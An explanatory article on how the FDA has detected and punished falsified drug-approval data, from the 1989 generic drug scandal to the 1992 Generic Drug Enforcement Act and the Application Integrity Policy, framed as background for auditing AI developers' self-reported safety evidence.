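# Data Integrity Enforcement in Drug Regulation and Its Lessons for Auditing AI Safety Evidence

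## How drug approval depends on data the applicant produces

Data integrity in drug regulation means that data stay complete, consistent and accurate from the first recording to submission and storage. It matters because regulators approve medicines mainly on data that somebody else collected. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medicine, but the company asking for approval, known as the applicant or sponsor, runs the tests or pays others to run them. Since the 1980s, a number of applicants and contractors have falsified test data, and the FDA has responded with record-keeping rules, inspections, statistical checks and penalties. Like drug companies, developers of advanced AI systems run many of the safety tests on their own products and report the results themselves, so the drug regulators' experience with false data may help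 anyone who has to check those reports.

### Who makes the data and what the FDA sees

According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process* page, the agency's drug centre "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research on standards. The company developing a new medicine does the chemistry and animal tests in its laboratories, makes the trial batches in its factories, and records how each batch turned out. Doctors at hospitals and clinics give the drug to patients and record what happens to them. Companies often hand parts of this work to a contract research organization (CRO), a firm that runs trials or analyses samples for a fee. The applicant is still responsible for the integrity of its study data, according to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* page.

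The company then gathers everything into a new drug application. According to *Step 4*, the FDA's public guide to the review, a medical officer and a statistician review the clinical data, a pharmacologist reviews the animal studies, and the team has six to ten months to decide on a complete application. Inspectors also travel to clinical sites to look for "fabrication, manipulation, or withholding of data".

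For the kind of study that supports most generic pills, reviewers receive each volunteer's drug concentration at each time point and the order in which the volunteer took the products, so they can redo the statistics themselves. They mostly do not receive the underlying records, which include the ward's notes on who swallowed what and when, the files from the laboratory instrument, the freezer logs, and the factory's batch records. Those stay with the company or its contractor until an inspector visits or a reviewer asks for them. With the dataset alone, a reviewer can check the arithmetic but cannot tell whether the tube labelled as volunteer 7's blood came from volunteer 7. The reviewer may also never learn of a study that the company leaves out of the application.

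### Generic drugs and the race to file first

Many of the best-known falsification cases involve generic drugs, and the law that created the modern generic industry helps to explain why. The Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act of 1984, usually called the Hatch-Waxman Act, set up the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA). The FDA's draft guidance *180-Day Exclusivity* (2017) explains that an ANDA applicant does not have to supply its own evidence that the drug is safe and effective, because it relies on what the FDA already found for the brand-name drug. The applicant has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form, route of administration and, with a few permitted differences, labelling. It also has to show that the two products are bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the active ingredient at nearly the same rate and to nearly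 the same extent. One study in a few dozen healthy people can therefore take the place of clinical trials in thousands of patients.

The Act also gave generic companies a reason to challenge patents. An applicant must tell the FDA that the brand-name company has listed no patents for the drug, that the patents have expired, that the applicant will wait until they expire, or that they are invalid, unenforceable or not infringed. The last of these, called a paragraph IV certification, legally counts as an act of infringement. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013), the brand-name company usually sues, and if it does so within 45 days, the FDA generally must withhold approval for 30 months while the courts work on the case. In return for taking the risk of being sued, the first company to file such a challenge gets 180 days of exclusive sales,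 counted from the day it starts selling, during which the FDA may not approve later challengers' generics.

The first filer makes most of its money from a generic during the six months of exclusivity, because prices fall as more producers enter. Conrad and Lutter (2019), in *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, compared manufacturers' prices for drugs that first met generic competition between 2015 and 2017. With one generic producer, the generic's price was 39% below the brand's earlier price. With two producers it was 54% below, with four 79%, and with six or more over 95%. The Supreme Court cited an estimate that exclusivity could be "worth several hundred million dollars". For a very big drug it can be worth more. The journalist Katherine Eban (2013), in *Dirty medicine*, an investigation for the magazine Fortune, reports that the Indian company Ranbaxy sold $600 million of generic Lipitor,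 a cholesterol drug, in its first six months. However, the FTC, the US competition agency, points out that the brand-name company can sell its own cheaper "authorized generic" during the 180 days. The first filer then faces the two-producer price in Conrad and Lutter's figures.

Eban writes that generic-drug executives used to camp in the FDA's parking lot to file their applications first. Under rules that Congress revised in 2003, companies that file on the same first day share first-filer exclusivity, but a company that files a day later gets none. FDA guidance says the application must be substantially complete on that first day, with all the required information. A company whose bioequivalence study fails a month beforehand therefore stands to lose a great deal, and it may not have time to repeat the study.

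### A bioequivalence study, step by step

About half of the abbreviated new drug applications (ANDAs) of the past twelve years included at least one bioequivalence study based on blood levels, according to *Common Bioequivalence Study Design Deficiencies and How to Avoid Them*, a presentation by FDA pharmacologist Zhang (2026). The FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) describes how the agency wants companies to run these studies.

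The volunteers are usually healthy adults, and at least twelve must yield usable data. In the standard design, each volunteer takes both products in random order and so serves as their own comparison. After an overnight fast, the volunteer swallows one product with a glass of water. Staff draw 12 to 18 blood samples, one before the dose and the rest over at least three half-lives of the drug, and record the clock time of each. A half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of the remaining drug. After a washout of more than five half-lives, the volunteer returns to take the other product. A laboratory measures the concentration of the drug in every sample.

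Two figures come out of each curve. Cmax is the highest concentration measured, which reflects how fast the drug gets in. AUC, the area under the curve of concentration against time, reflects how much gets in overall. Here is an invented volunteer, with six samples instead of the usual dozen or more and concentrations in nanograms per millilitre:

| Hours after dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
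| Generic | 0 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Brand-name | 0 | 70 | 110 | 76 | 32 | 10 |

Cmax is 100 for the generic and 110 for the brand, a test/reference ratio of 0.91. The AUC is the sum of each time interval's length multiplied by the average concentration across it. This is 30 + 80 + 170 + 200 + 80 = 560 for the generic and 611 for the brand, a ratio of 0.92.

Now suppose that twelve volunteers finish the study and that their Cmax ratios are 0.95, 1.02, 0.88, 0.91, 1.10, 0.97, 0.85, 1.05, 0.93, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.45. The analysis uses logarithms, because on a log scale 0.80 and 1.25 lie equally far from 1. The mean of the twelve logs is −0.1074 and their standard deviation is 0.2302. Leaving aside the adjustments that a full analysis makes for the order of treatment, the 90% confidence interval is

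mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n) = −0.1074 ± 1.796 × (0.2302 / √12) = −0.1074 ± 0.1193

where t is the standard multiplier for twelve observations. Converted back from logs, the average ratio is 89.8% and the interval runs from 79.7% to 101.2%. The FDA wants the whole interval between 80.00% and 125.00%, so the study fails, by three tenths of a percentage point, even though its average sits well inside the range. (People sometimes read the range as permission to put 20% less drug in the pill. It is not: the drug content of the two batches should differ by no more than 5%.)

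One volunteer caused the failure. Without the 0.45, the interval would be 91.6% to 99.8%, an easy pass. But the FDA does not let an applicant drop a reading merely because it is a statistical outlier. To exclude a reading, the applicant needs a record, made at the time, of a protocol violation, such as a clinician's note after a mouth check that the volunteer had not swallowed the tablet. The applicant must still submit that volunteer's data, with a flag. It must also report failed studies of the same formulation and explain why they failed.

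The test differs for some drugs. If a drug's blood levels vary widely from one dose to the next in the same person, the FDA allows a method that scales the limits to that variability. If a small change in dose can do serious harm, the FDA asks for a study in which volunteers take each product twice, so that it can compare the products' variability as well as their averages.

This arithmetic is useful only if the volunteers took the drugs listed in the study records. Some companies have tested the brand-name drug against itself, which gives a ratio close to 1. Partly for that reason, federal rules require companies or their laboratories to keep samples of both study products for five years.

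### Stability testing

A bioequivalence study tests the drug as it was on the day of dosing, but patients may take it two years later, after it has been stored through a hot summer. Stability testing measures how the drug changes over that time. The company stores packaged samples at controlled temperature and humidity, typically some at room conditions and others at around 40°C and 75% humidity to speed up ageing. At fixed intervals, often every three months in the first year, a laboratory removes some samples and measures how much active ingredient remains, how much has broken down into other substances and how well the tablets still dissolve. The expiry date is based on these results.

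Eban describes the exhibit batches that ANDA applicants have to use for such tests. These are meant to be large enough to show that the company can make the drug on a commercial scale, since a small laboratory batch is cheaper and easier to control. The results also take time. A laboratory that forgets its six-month test cannot go back and do it, and a company in a hurry to file cannot get six months of ageing in six weeks, so both have a motive to record a false date.

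### Error, sloppiness, manipulation and fabrication

The twelfth volunteer's ratio of 0.45 could have several explanations. A technician may have made an error, typing 45 where the instrument had printed 95, which checking the instrument's file would correct. Or the ward staff may have been sloppy and skipped the mouth checks, so nobody knows whether the volunteer swallowed the tablet. In that case the reading may still be good, but nobody can confirm it from the study's records.

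Manipulation starts with real data and distorts the result. The laboratory might keep retesting the volunteer's samples until it gets a higher figure, then report only that figure, a practice known as testing into compliance. Fabrication means making up data, such as concentrations for blood that nobody analysed or a mouth-check note that someone writes after seeing the failed result.

Real cases are often harder to classify. Zhang describes applicants whose studies failed and who then enrolled more volunteers until they passed, or added variables to the statistical model to get a pass. The FDA rejected both. The objection is statistical as well as moral. With a 90% confidence interval, a generic whose true value lies at the edge of the acceptable range has about a 5% chance of passing, and a company that can add volunteers after each failure gets repeated chances to pass. Adding volunteers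 is acceptable if it was planned in the protocol, with a correction for the extra analysis. Yet a company that reworks a failed study to get a pass, and says so in its application, has done a bad analysis openly, which is very different from hiding the first result.

In *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (2026), Ren, also of the FDA, describes a study in which reviewers found that concentration values differed from one report to another. With the corrected values, the study no longer passed, and the reviewers suspected deliberate bias. A copying mistake can look the same as manipulation in a single case, but manipulation tends to show up as repeated mistakes that favour the applicant.

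The FDA can reject a study without establishing whether anyone committed fraud. It has to conclude that it cannot rely on the data, and missing records may be enough for that, whatever anyone intended. A prosecutor who alleges fraud has to prove intent. Regulators take poor record-keeping so seriously partly because an inspector may be unable to tell whether a laboratory destroyed its notes or was too lazy to keep proper ones.

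### The applicant's interest in the result

The company that gains from a drug's approval also produces the evidence for it. Gary Buehler, who ran the FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in 2009, "We depend on that information to be truthful" (quoted in Eban). He added that the "whole house of cards" would fall if applicants did not behave ethically.

There are decent reasons to have the applicant produce the data. The company knows its product best, and it bears the cost of the many candidates that fail. An agency that ran every trial itself would need a much larger budget and would face its own pressures, from politicians and patients who want drugs sooner. But the company also has the strongest motive to cheat, and it holds the raw records. For a generic, approval can depend on slight numerical differences in one small study.

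Hiring an outside contract research organization (CRO) to run the study is of limited help. The applicant chooses and pays the CRO, and a CRO whose studies often fail may well lose customers. A single CRO also works for many applicants at once, so bad practice there can spoil data for drugs from companies that did nothing wrong. Ren lists six CROs whose data integrity problems led the FDA to issue public notices between 2011 and 2025.

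## The 1989 generic drug scandal and the Generic Drug Enforcement Act

The 1989 scandal began with a complaint about slow reviews. Mylan, a generic manufacturer, applied in November 1984 to sell clonidine, a blood pressure drug. Its chairman, Roy McKnight, later described the review to a House subcommittee, as reported in the Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter on drug regulation. When the application was nearly ready, the FDA's generic drugs division gave it to a second reviewer, who started over. She recommended approval, but her boss, Charles Chang, left the file on a shelf for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started over. Approval came in June 1987, after the FDA had approved at least four competitors. Two of them, Par and American Therapeutics, turned out to have been paying FDA staff.

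Mylan also estimated that it lost $10 million in sales of ibuprofen, where it had expected to be first. In March 1987 a former FDA chemist told the company that others were buying faster reviews and that people in the division were deliberately obstructing Mylan. A company in that position had reason to keep quiet, since the same reviewers would handle its next application. McKnight testified that after the rumours spread, an FDA chemist told Mylan it would never get approvals for its factory in Puerto Rico.

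The FDA also had warnings. According to the Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes "Two More" FDAers Being Investigated by U.S. Attorney*, Marvin Seife, who ran the division, received an anonymous call in December 1985 about Chang and an executive of American Therapeutics. Seife told the agency's ethics office, heard nothing back, and began steering that company's applications, and later those of several other firms, away from Chang. He did not look into whether Chang was holding up any other company's applications.

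Mylan hired private detectives. In an account from Lachman Consultants, a regulatory consultancy, a former official of the generics office calls the operation the "Garbage Can Caper" and says a detective collected the suspect's rubbish on the night he put it out, searched it, and returned it before the truck came. The detectives found torn copies of pages from American Therapeutics' application for an antidepressant in a bin outside Chang's house. James Ritz, a former FDA investigator, recalled in an FDA (2001) oral history interview that a Mylan representative took the company's information to FDA headquarters, where nobody acted on it. In June 1988 Mylan went to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations, chaired by John Dingell, which opened its inquiry in July.

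Federal prosecutors brought the first charges in late April 1989, against an FDA chemist and a drug company executive (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). By July they had charged three reviewers. Chang pleaded guilty to two racketeering counts over a free trip to Hong Kong and some furniture, and told the court that he had given American Therapeutics information from competitors' files. Dingell counted seven people, out of a staff of 30, who had taken or been offered money or gifts. At least two turned down large sums. Ritz remembered a reviewer who found $20,000 in an envelope a visitor had dropped on his desk. The reviewer reported it right away, and still shook when the subject came up years later.

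### Taking the applications to the factories

A company that pays for a quick review may still have a good drug, but in December 1990 American Therapeutics agreed to withdraw nine applications because they contained false statements. In July 1989 Gerald Meyer, deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, had told the subcommittee that the company submitted quality applications and that even "the most virtuous, picky reviewers" finished them faster than most.

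In April and May 1989, the FDA sent inspectors to 12 generic companies. On each visit they brought copies of at least three applications, according to the Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*, and compared them with the plant's own records. Only two companies, Able Labs and Zenith, came out basically clean. Reviewers could not have made this comparison from their desks, and the agency made even its inspection reports hard for them to get. Seife acknowledged that reviewers had filed freedom-of-information requests for the reports and had received copies edited as if for the public.

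At Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, inspector Laurence Daurio first found overstated batch sizes, missing inventory records, and differences between the company's papers and the FDA's. Vitarine recalled 12 drugs in mid-May. Its executives then told Daurio that Steven Colton, the former head of research and development, had not been making batches the way the records described, and a notebook kept by one of Colton's subordinates confirmed it. The company eventually told Daurio that in five bioequivalence studies, the laboratory had received the brand-name drug instead of Vitarine's. Vitarine had put only one of the five generics on sale, its version of SmithKline's blood pressure pill Dyazide.

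The volunteers swallowed capsules that had Vitarine's shell but SmithKline's drug inside, and the laboratory measured their blood. The results looked like those of a good generic, so nothing in the study data would have alerted a reviewer.

Dyazide was also hard to copy. According to the Pink Sheet, Dingell later said that one lot of Dyazide might not be bioequivalent to another under the FDA's usual limits. An honest competitor had to match its own version to a product that varied between lots, while a company that tested Dyazide against itself needed only two similar lots.

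### Bolar and the retained capsules

Vitarine had used PharmaKinetics, a CRO in Baltimore. In 1986 it had also tested a generic Dyazide for Bolar, one of the country's biggest generic companies. The Pink Sheet's *PharmaKinetics Former Chief Scientist Perkal Pleads Guilty* gives the sequence of events from the court's statement of facts.

On 23 June 1989 Mark Perkal, the laboratory's chief scientist, heard about Vitarine and checked the capsules left over from Bolar's study. Their contents were closer in colour to SmithKline's product than to Bolar's. The laboratory's chief executive phoned Bolar on the 26th, and two Bolar executives arrived the next day. They admitted the substitution and asked Perkal to let them replace the capsules before the FDA came for them. Perkal refused several times. The executives threatened to withdraw future business and leave existing bills unpaid, and said that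 if Bolar went down, PharmaKinetics would go down too. Perkal said he would consider it only after consulting his rabbi, so the three of them flew to New York. The rabbi concluded that Bolar would not give up, and advised Perkal to take as little part as possible in any switch. One of the executives swapped the capsules on 28 June. The FDA collected them on the 30th, and Perkal later wrote a memo that misrepresented his dealings with Bolar.

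The swap did not protect Bolar, because other evidence survived. The Pink Sheet's *SmithKline Attacks Generic Substitution for Dyazide* reported that laboratory memos from June described the test capsules' contents as "darker yellow" than other Bolar samples. Dingell's staff told the FDA about the memos on 1 August. Inspectors had also gone through Bolar's batch records, which, according to the Pink Sheet, showed both active ingredients arriving after the date Bolar had supposedly used them. Bolar then produced a one-page handwritten record, which it called the original. Employees had filled in the five-page typed version in its application some time after the batch was made and backdated it.

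The FDA still had difficulty establishing whether volunteers had taken the batch described in the application. It moved to withdraw approval anyway, on the grounds that the application contained untrue statements and that no reliable evidence of equivalence remained. In October 1989 it gave the drug a BX rating, which means the data are insufficient to treat a generic as equivalent to the brand. Bolar's version left the market in January 1990. Prosecutors said $140 million of it had been sold by then, according to *Drug Firm Said to Give FDA False Test Product* (Roanoke Times, 1991).

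PharmaKinetics had caught Bolar at this before. In 1982 it refused to test tablets that looked to its staff like Mellaril, a brand-name psychiatric drug. It wrote to Bolar, its customer, about the problem. Bolar sent new tablets, and the study went ahead. The FDA found the letter only in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*.

Geneva Pharmaceuticals applied in March 1989 to sell a legitimate generic version of Dyazide and waited two years and four months for approval. The FDA had asked for extra tests, partly because of Bolar and Vitarine, according to the Pink Sheet's *Geneva Pharmaceuticals Has First Legitimate AB-Rated Generic Dyazide*.

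### Par's tablets and the missing raw material

Par made its switch during an inspection. The inspector, Gary Tunkavige, had asked for tablets left over from the bioequivalence study of Par's generic version of Maxzide, a brand-name blood pressure drug made by Mylan. On 6 July 1989 R. K. Patel, one of Par's founders, arranged for him to get tablets from current production instead. Another Par official saw the switch, and the matter reached the board. Par told the FDA on 21 July, according to Citeline's *Par's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*. Dingell suspected that the study tablets had been disguised Maxzide. The FDA thought they might have lacked sodium bicarbonate, an ingredient listed in the application. Either way, the inspector had left with genuine Par tablets, and Dingell conceded that a routine inspection would probably not have uncovered the fraud.

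The same inspection found that Par's records for orphengesic, a muscle relaxant, falsely described a test batch of 50,000 tablets, when the company had drawn only enough raw material for 25,000. At Quad, Par's subsidiary, inspectors found that "production" batches had come from the research laboratory. Lachman Consultants mentions a company that mixed sterile injectables in beakers and passed them off as full-size batches.

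Purchase and stock records helped expose fraud at several of these companies. The Pink Sheet reported in December 1990 that Halsey Drug's records showed raw materials arriving after the batch they had supposedly gone into. Someone who rewrites a batch record also has to make the stock records match, and needs the stockroom staff to cooperate. Par employees refused when R. K. Patel told them to falsify an inventory card during an inspection.

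Some companies hid their true records. At Par, Tunkavige found a school composition book marked "off-the-record", with notes on unauthorised reworking and on an attempt to raise a cream's potency by evaporating some of its water. The Department of Justice says that Bolar kept a second set of records to show inspectors. A reviewer who read only the application would have seen a complete and consistent file.

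The companies' own audits had the same weakness. American Therapeutics hired a consultant to check its applications. The FDA rechecked the first four and found false information or discrepancies in all of them that the consultant had missed. Paul Vogel, who led the FDA's compliance work on generics, warned of audits "confirming that false records corroborate each other". He wanted Par's auditors to interview the people named in the records, but some of those people did not want to talk.

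### The count and the fines

The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (July 1991) counted four agency employees who had accepted illegal gratuities and eleven generic companies that had falsified data. Later counts were higher. Lachman Consultants lists criminal convictions of 22 companies and 70 individuals, over $50 million in fines, and hundreds of withdrawn applications. Ritz, who worked on the prosecutions through most of the 1990s, estimated that they involved about 35 companies and 140 prosecutions of individuals, some of whom were prosecuted twice. His figures include later cases against brand-name firms.

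Ritz said that inspectors found problems at all 30 of the leading generic companies, a harsher account than the 1989 reports gave. He could not say that all of them had committed fraud, but he said prosecutors had more cases than they had people to handle, so the convictions probably understate how common fraud was.

The fines for bribery were modest. In January 1990 a judge fined Quad $250,000 and Par $150,000, according to the Pink Sheet's *Par/Quad Fined Over $400,000 for Illegal Gratuities Paid by Former Execs*. Quad's former president had paid reviewers a total of $32,000. American Therapeutics pleaded guilty to paying off FDA employees, and its chief executive became a fugitive after being convicted of bribery.

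Penalties for false data were larger. Par paid $2.5 million in November 1991 to settle ten felony counts, one of them over its Maxzide data, according to the Pink Sheet's *Ex-PBI and Par Execs Charged with Making False Statements*. The Pink Sheet's *Bolar, Vitarine and Execs Raisfeld and Jordan Indicted* reports that Bolar pleaded guilty to 20 counts in March 1991 and agreed to pay $10 million, which is about 7% of its sales of generic Dyazide. Bolar also agreed to give up virtually all its approved generics, which must have hurt it more. Colton of Vitarine got 27 months in prison, and PharmaKinetics paid $200,000 for obstructing justice.

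The harm to patients is hard to gauge. Lachman Consultants sees no apparent threat to public health, but Ritz was less comfortable. He described companies that ground up crumbled tablets, added more binder, and pressed them again without a new study. This might not matter much for many drugs, but some heart drugs have a narrow gap between too small a dose and too large a one.

### The 1992 Act

In July 1989 Dingell was pressing the FDA to conclude that it already had the power to exclude corrupt companies. In 1991 the agency adopted a policy of suspending scientific review for applicants whose data it had reason to doubt. The Generic Drug Enforcement Act put penalties into law on 13 May 1992. Its best-known tool is debarment, a ban on taking part in drug applications. The terms below come from the U.S. Code's *Debarment, temporary denial of approval, and suspension*.

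| | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| FDA must debar | Federal felony over the development or approval of a generic application: 1 to 10 years, or permanently for a further offence within 10 years of debarment | Federal felony over the development, approval or regulation of any drug: permanently |
| FDA may debar | Federal misdemeanour or state felony over a generic application, or conspiracy: up to 5 years | Lesser drug offences; certain other felonies such as bribery or fraud; taking a material part in someone else's offence; senior managers who knew of a colleague's crime and did nothing: up to 5 years |

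A debarred company cannot submit a generic application or help with anyone else's. A debarred individual cannot work "in any capacity", even in a job unrelated to drugs, for a company that has an approved or pending drug application, which rules out nearly every drug manufacturer. Every applicant must certify that it did not and will not use a debarred person's services in connection with the application. Generic applicants must also list relevant convictions from the past five years, including those of affiliated people who worked on the application.

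Under the Act, the FDA can end a company's mandatory debarment early if the board and senior managers neither authorised nor recklessly tolerated the crime, everyone involved has left drug development work, and the company disclosed all wrongdoing promptly. A permanently debarred individual who gives substantial help to investigators can have the ban shortened, but to no less than one year.

Convictions take years, and the Act provides for FDA action before then. The FDA may refuse to approve a company's generic applications for up to 18 months if the company is under active federal criminal investigation, the FDA finds that it paid bribes or made a pattern of knowingly false statements, and there is a significant question about the approval process or the data. If prosecutors bring charges, the FDA can extend the refusal for up to 18 more months. In worse cases, involving two or more drugs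 or flagrant and repeated manufacturing violations, it must order the company to stop distributing the affected drugs. It must make an exception in some cases where patients would otherwise face a shortage of the drug.

Section 335c requires the FDA to withdraw a generic approval that a company obtained or sped up through bribery, fraud or a material false statement. It also allows the agency to withdraw an approval if the company has repeatedly shown that it cannot make the drug as its application describes and has shipped, or tried to ship, the defective product.

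Section 335b adds civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $1 million per violation for a company. They cover knowingly false statements in connection with a generic application, bribes, obstruction, hiding facts that the company had a duty to disclose, and hiring a debarred person. After offering a hearing, the FDA can impose these penalties without a criminal conviction. It can also pay a reward to an informant.

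Company debarment applies mainly to generic drugmakers. A brand-name company that falsifies a new drug application does not face debarment for it, although the individuals responsible do. Representative Henry Waxman, co-author of the 1984 Act, objected to singling out one industry. The Pink Sheet reported that he wanted sanctions to deter "any wrongdoing by anybody who has business with the FDA". Dingell replied that the breadth of the scandal called for unique remedies. Waxman had the better argument, at least in hindsight. Ritz recalled that the same task force later prosecuted Warner-Lambert, a brand-name company, for falsified applications and won a fine of about $11 million.

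### Test batches and retained samples

The FDA also set a minimum size for test batches. For tablets and capsules, it generally asks for at least a tenth of the planned production batch or 100,000 units, whichever is larger. Par's orphengesic batch would have fallen short even at the size Par claimed. The minimum has little effect unless someone checks the reported batch size against the stock records. By 1993, the FDA's priorities for pre-approval inspections included generic versions of the 200 most prescribed drugs. For drugs outside the priority groups, a company's first application could trigger an inspection.

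The rule on retained samples deals with substitution more directly. FDA issued an interim version in November 1990 and the final version, *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993), in April 1993. The applicant sends the laboratory more of its own product and the brand-name drug than the study needs. The laboratory picks at random which containers to use and keeps the rest in their original packaging. If the applicant chose the reserve, it could send brand-name pills for the volunteers and its own pills for storage. Whoever ran the study, or an independent storage company, keeps the samples for at least five years after approval. An applicant that refuses to hand them over risks losing the approval.

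Drug companies objected that many pills would expire before the five years ended. The FDA answered that it mainly wanted to know who had made them. A generic usually has different fillers, binders and lubricants from the brand, and a chemist can still detect those after the expiry date.

The rule would have made Vitarine's substitutions riskier, since the evidence would have stayed at the laboratory. It would have helped less against Bolar, because the laboratory, PharmaKinetics, already had Bolar's capsules. PharmaKinetics noticed that they were wrong and then let Bolar in. The FDA asked for comments on sealed packages, restricted storage areas and a named custodian when it published the interim rule, according to the Pink Sheet. Those measures might have slowed Perkal's visitors down, though a seal offers little protection if the custodian is afraid of losing the account. Retained pills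 also don't prove whose blood the laboratory tested, which later became a problem at other CROs.

Keeping the samples was also expensive. The 1993 rule required enough of each product to run all the application's release tests five times, and companies complained about the cost and storage space for two decades. In 2024 the FDA said it would generally accept 30 single-dose units of each product, according to Lachman Consultants' *FDA Lowers the Number of Required BA/BE Reserve Samples in Revised Guidance* (2024). It still prohibits returning samples to the applicant. Some laboratories have kept no samples, and FDA's *Retention Samples* page lists missing samples among the most common findings in inspections of these studies' sites.

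## The FDA Application Integrity Policy

Debarment usually has to wait for a criminal conviction, and in the meantime the company can keep filing applications. The FDA addressed this problem with the Application Integrity Policy (AIP), which it adopted in 1991, eight months before the Generic Drug Enforcement Act became law. If the agency has good reason to doubt a company's data, it stops reviewing the science in the company's applications until it has checked whether it can rely on the data. It can do this without a conviction or even a criminal charge.

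FDA published the policy in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), along with replies to 44 comments, most of them from drug manufacturers and their trade associations. The same text is still in effect as Compliance Policy Guide 120.100. Much of the detail on how the policy works comes from FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of procedures it wrote for its staff in 1998.

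### From suspicion to a letter

The process starts with a wrongful act, which the staff procedures define as any act that may subvert the integrity of the review process. Examples include paying bribes, forging data and leaving out a material fact. A pattern of errors, meaning more than one instance, also counts, even if the cause was incompetence or poor written procedures.

The wrongful act must also raise a significant question about whether the data are reliable. A reviewer can ask a laboratory to correct a single typing error. But if the laboratory has made such errors in three studies, the FDA may reasonably doubt the data in a fourth, and it can invoke the policy even if nobody intended to deceive it.

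Usually the problem affects at least two applications. When only one is in doubt, staff can normally use the ordinary process to refuse it or withdraw its approval. The exception is a company-wide fault, such as untrained employees or missing procedures, because the next application will probably have it too.

An FDA field office investigates how far the problem goes and sends a recommendation to the centre that reviews the product, such as the drug or device centre. The centre's director signs the letter to the company. The letter describes what the FDA found, lists the company's applications and identifies the affected ones. The company has ten days to tell the agency what it intends to do about each of them, and it may withdraw some.

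The company generally gets no notice before this letter, according to *What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You* (Gibbs, 2005), a lawyer's guide for medical device companies. The letter is rarely a surprise, though, because an inspection usually precedes it. Inspectors who find problems leave a Form FDA 483, which lists the objectionable conditions they saw. Gibbs advises companies to reply with particular care if inspectors use the form to question the accuracy of their data.

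### The validity assessment

After the FDA sends the letter, reviewers set aside the affected applications, including any that arrive later. They may continue a review already under way to a logical stopping point, but they must not tell the company about any deficiencies they notice.

The FDA then carries out a validity assessment, in which it determines the extent of the wrongdoing, inspects the company and reviews the company's own audit. If one employee was solely responsible and could have affected only two applications, the assessment may cover just those two. It can also cover everything from one site. In 2009 the FDA stopped reviewing any Ranbaxy application with data from the company's Paonta Sahib plant in India, as FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews* reported.

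If the data prove reliable, the scientific review can resume. If the FDA finds that fraud has made the data unreliable, it ordinarily refuses the application, or moves to withdraw the approval if it has already granted one. It may also seek a recall, or ask for new tests of drugs that are hard to make or whose useful dose is close to a harmful one. Deferring review does not itself take drugs off the market, so a company with twenty approved generics can keep selling them unless the FDA takes one of these further steps.

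### The four corrective actions

To regain the FDA's confidence, a company ordinarily has to cooperate fully with federal investigators, remove the people involved, investigate itself with outside help, and commit in writing to a plan to prevent further problems.

The second of these means taking authority over FDA-regulated matters away from anyone who "may have been" associated with the wrongful acts. One commenter pointed out that practically every job in a drug company involves such matters. The FDA replied that it was not asking for dismissals and that companies could give these people other work or put them on leave.

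FDA's *Points to Consider for Internal Reviews and Corrective Action Operating Plans* is a separate guide to the internal review. Much of it seems to respond to the tricks of 1989. Under the guide, the consultant should ask employees whether the initials on a record are theirs, then check time cards and holiday records to see whether they were at work that day. Suppliers should confirm what they delivered and when. The consultant should also find out whether the equipment could have produced the quantity in the batch record and whether anyone kept private notes, as someone at Par did. If one chemist falsified results, the company should look at the chemist's supervisor and coworkers, and at everything else the chemist worked on.

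The consultant must have had no part in the activities under audit, and should know the product and the kind of operation. Accountants, lawyers and criminal investigators may not be qualified to run the audit alone, but they can help. The company may not alter the consultant's reports, even in draft. The FDA gets each report at the same time as the company, and the final report must state how many drafts there were and where they are kept. A company that pressured its consultant to soften a finding would therefore leave evidence of the change.

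Gibbs explains that companies dislike this arrangement because they cannot comment on the audit report before the FDA reads it, and they may find it harder to keep the report from opponents in a lawsuit. The FDA does not normally ask to see audit reports, so a company can correct mistakes in them and keep them private.

The written plan must include an analysis of the audit's findings, a timetable, the names of the people responsible for each correction, and an ethics programme. The chief executive, or whoever is most responsible for the company's operations, signs a commitment to carry out the plan, often as part of a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce.

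### Getting off the list

The FDA publishes the names of firms under the policy. To get off the list, a firm must conduct a credible internal review, carry out a corrective plan, and withdraw its questionable applications. An FDA field office reinspects the firm and confirms all this in a memo to the centre, whose director signs a second letter. The FDA lifts the policy from all the affected applications together, so a firm cannot get its best product released early by correcting that application alone.

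In practice the steps are sequential. Gibbs describes a device company that hires an auditor acceptable to the FDA, submits an audit plan, waits for approval, and has the audits done. The company's own corrective plan generally has to wait for the auditor's reports and must include the full text of its main new procedures. After the FDA approves the plan, its district office is expected to inspect within 60 days. Gibbs reports that every device company that had reached this inspection had come off the list, but none in less than a year.

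The revision history of FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* gives both dates for four firms:

| Firm | Added | Removed | Approximate time on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic Products Corporation | March 2004 | September 2005 | 1½ years |
| Plus Orthopedics | April 2004 | September 2007 | 3½ years |
| Applied Biotech | March 2005 | July 2010 | 5 years |
| Hill Dermaceuticals | October 2011 | December 2021 | 10 years |

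Swit (2017), in *The Application Integrity Program (AIP)*, is more pessimistic than Gibbs. Michael Swit, a former general counsel of Par who helped the company recover from the generic drug scandal, told a conference of food and drug lawyers that only a handful of firms had survived the list, typically after at least four years. He added that a listing usually came with prosecutions and with lawsuits from competitors and shareholders. It is therefore hard to know how many of the other firms failed because of the policy itself.

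### The choices the FDA defended

Several commenters wanted the FDA to prove intent before it invoked the policy. The agency refused because sloppy data can be as unreliable as invented data, but it said a company might be able to correct an isolated clerical error by amending its application. This position makes sense if the aim is to protect the review rather than to punish anyone, although it may put a careless company on the same public list as companies that forged data.

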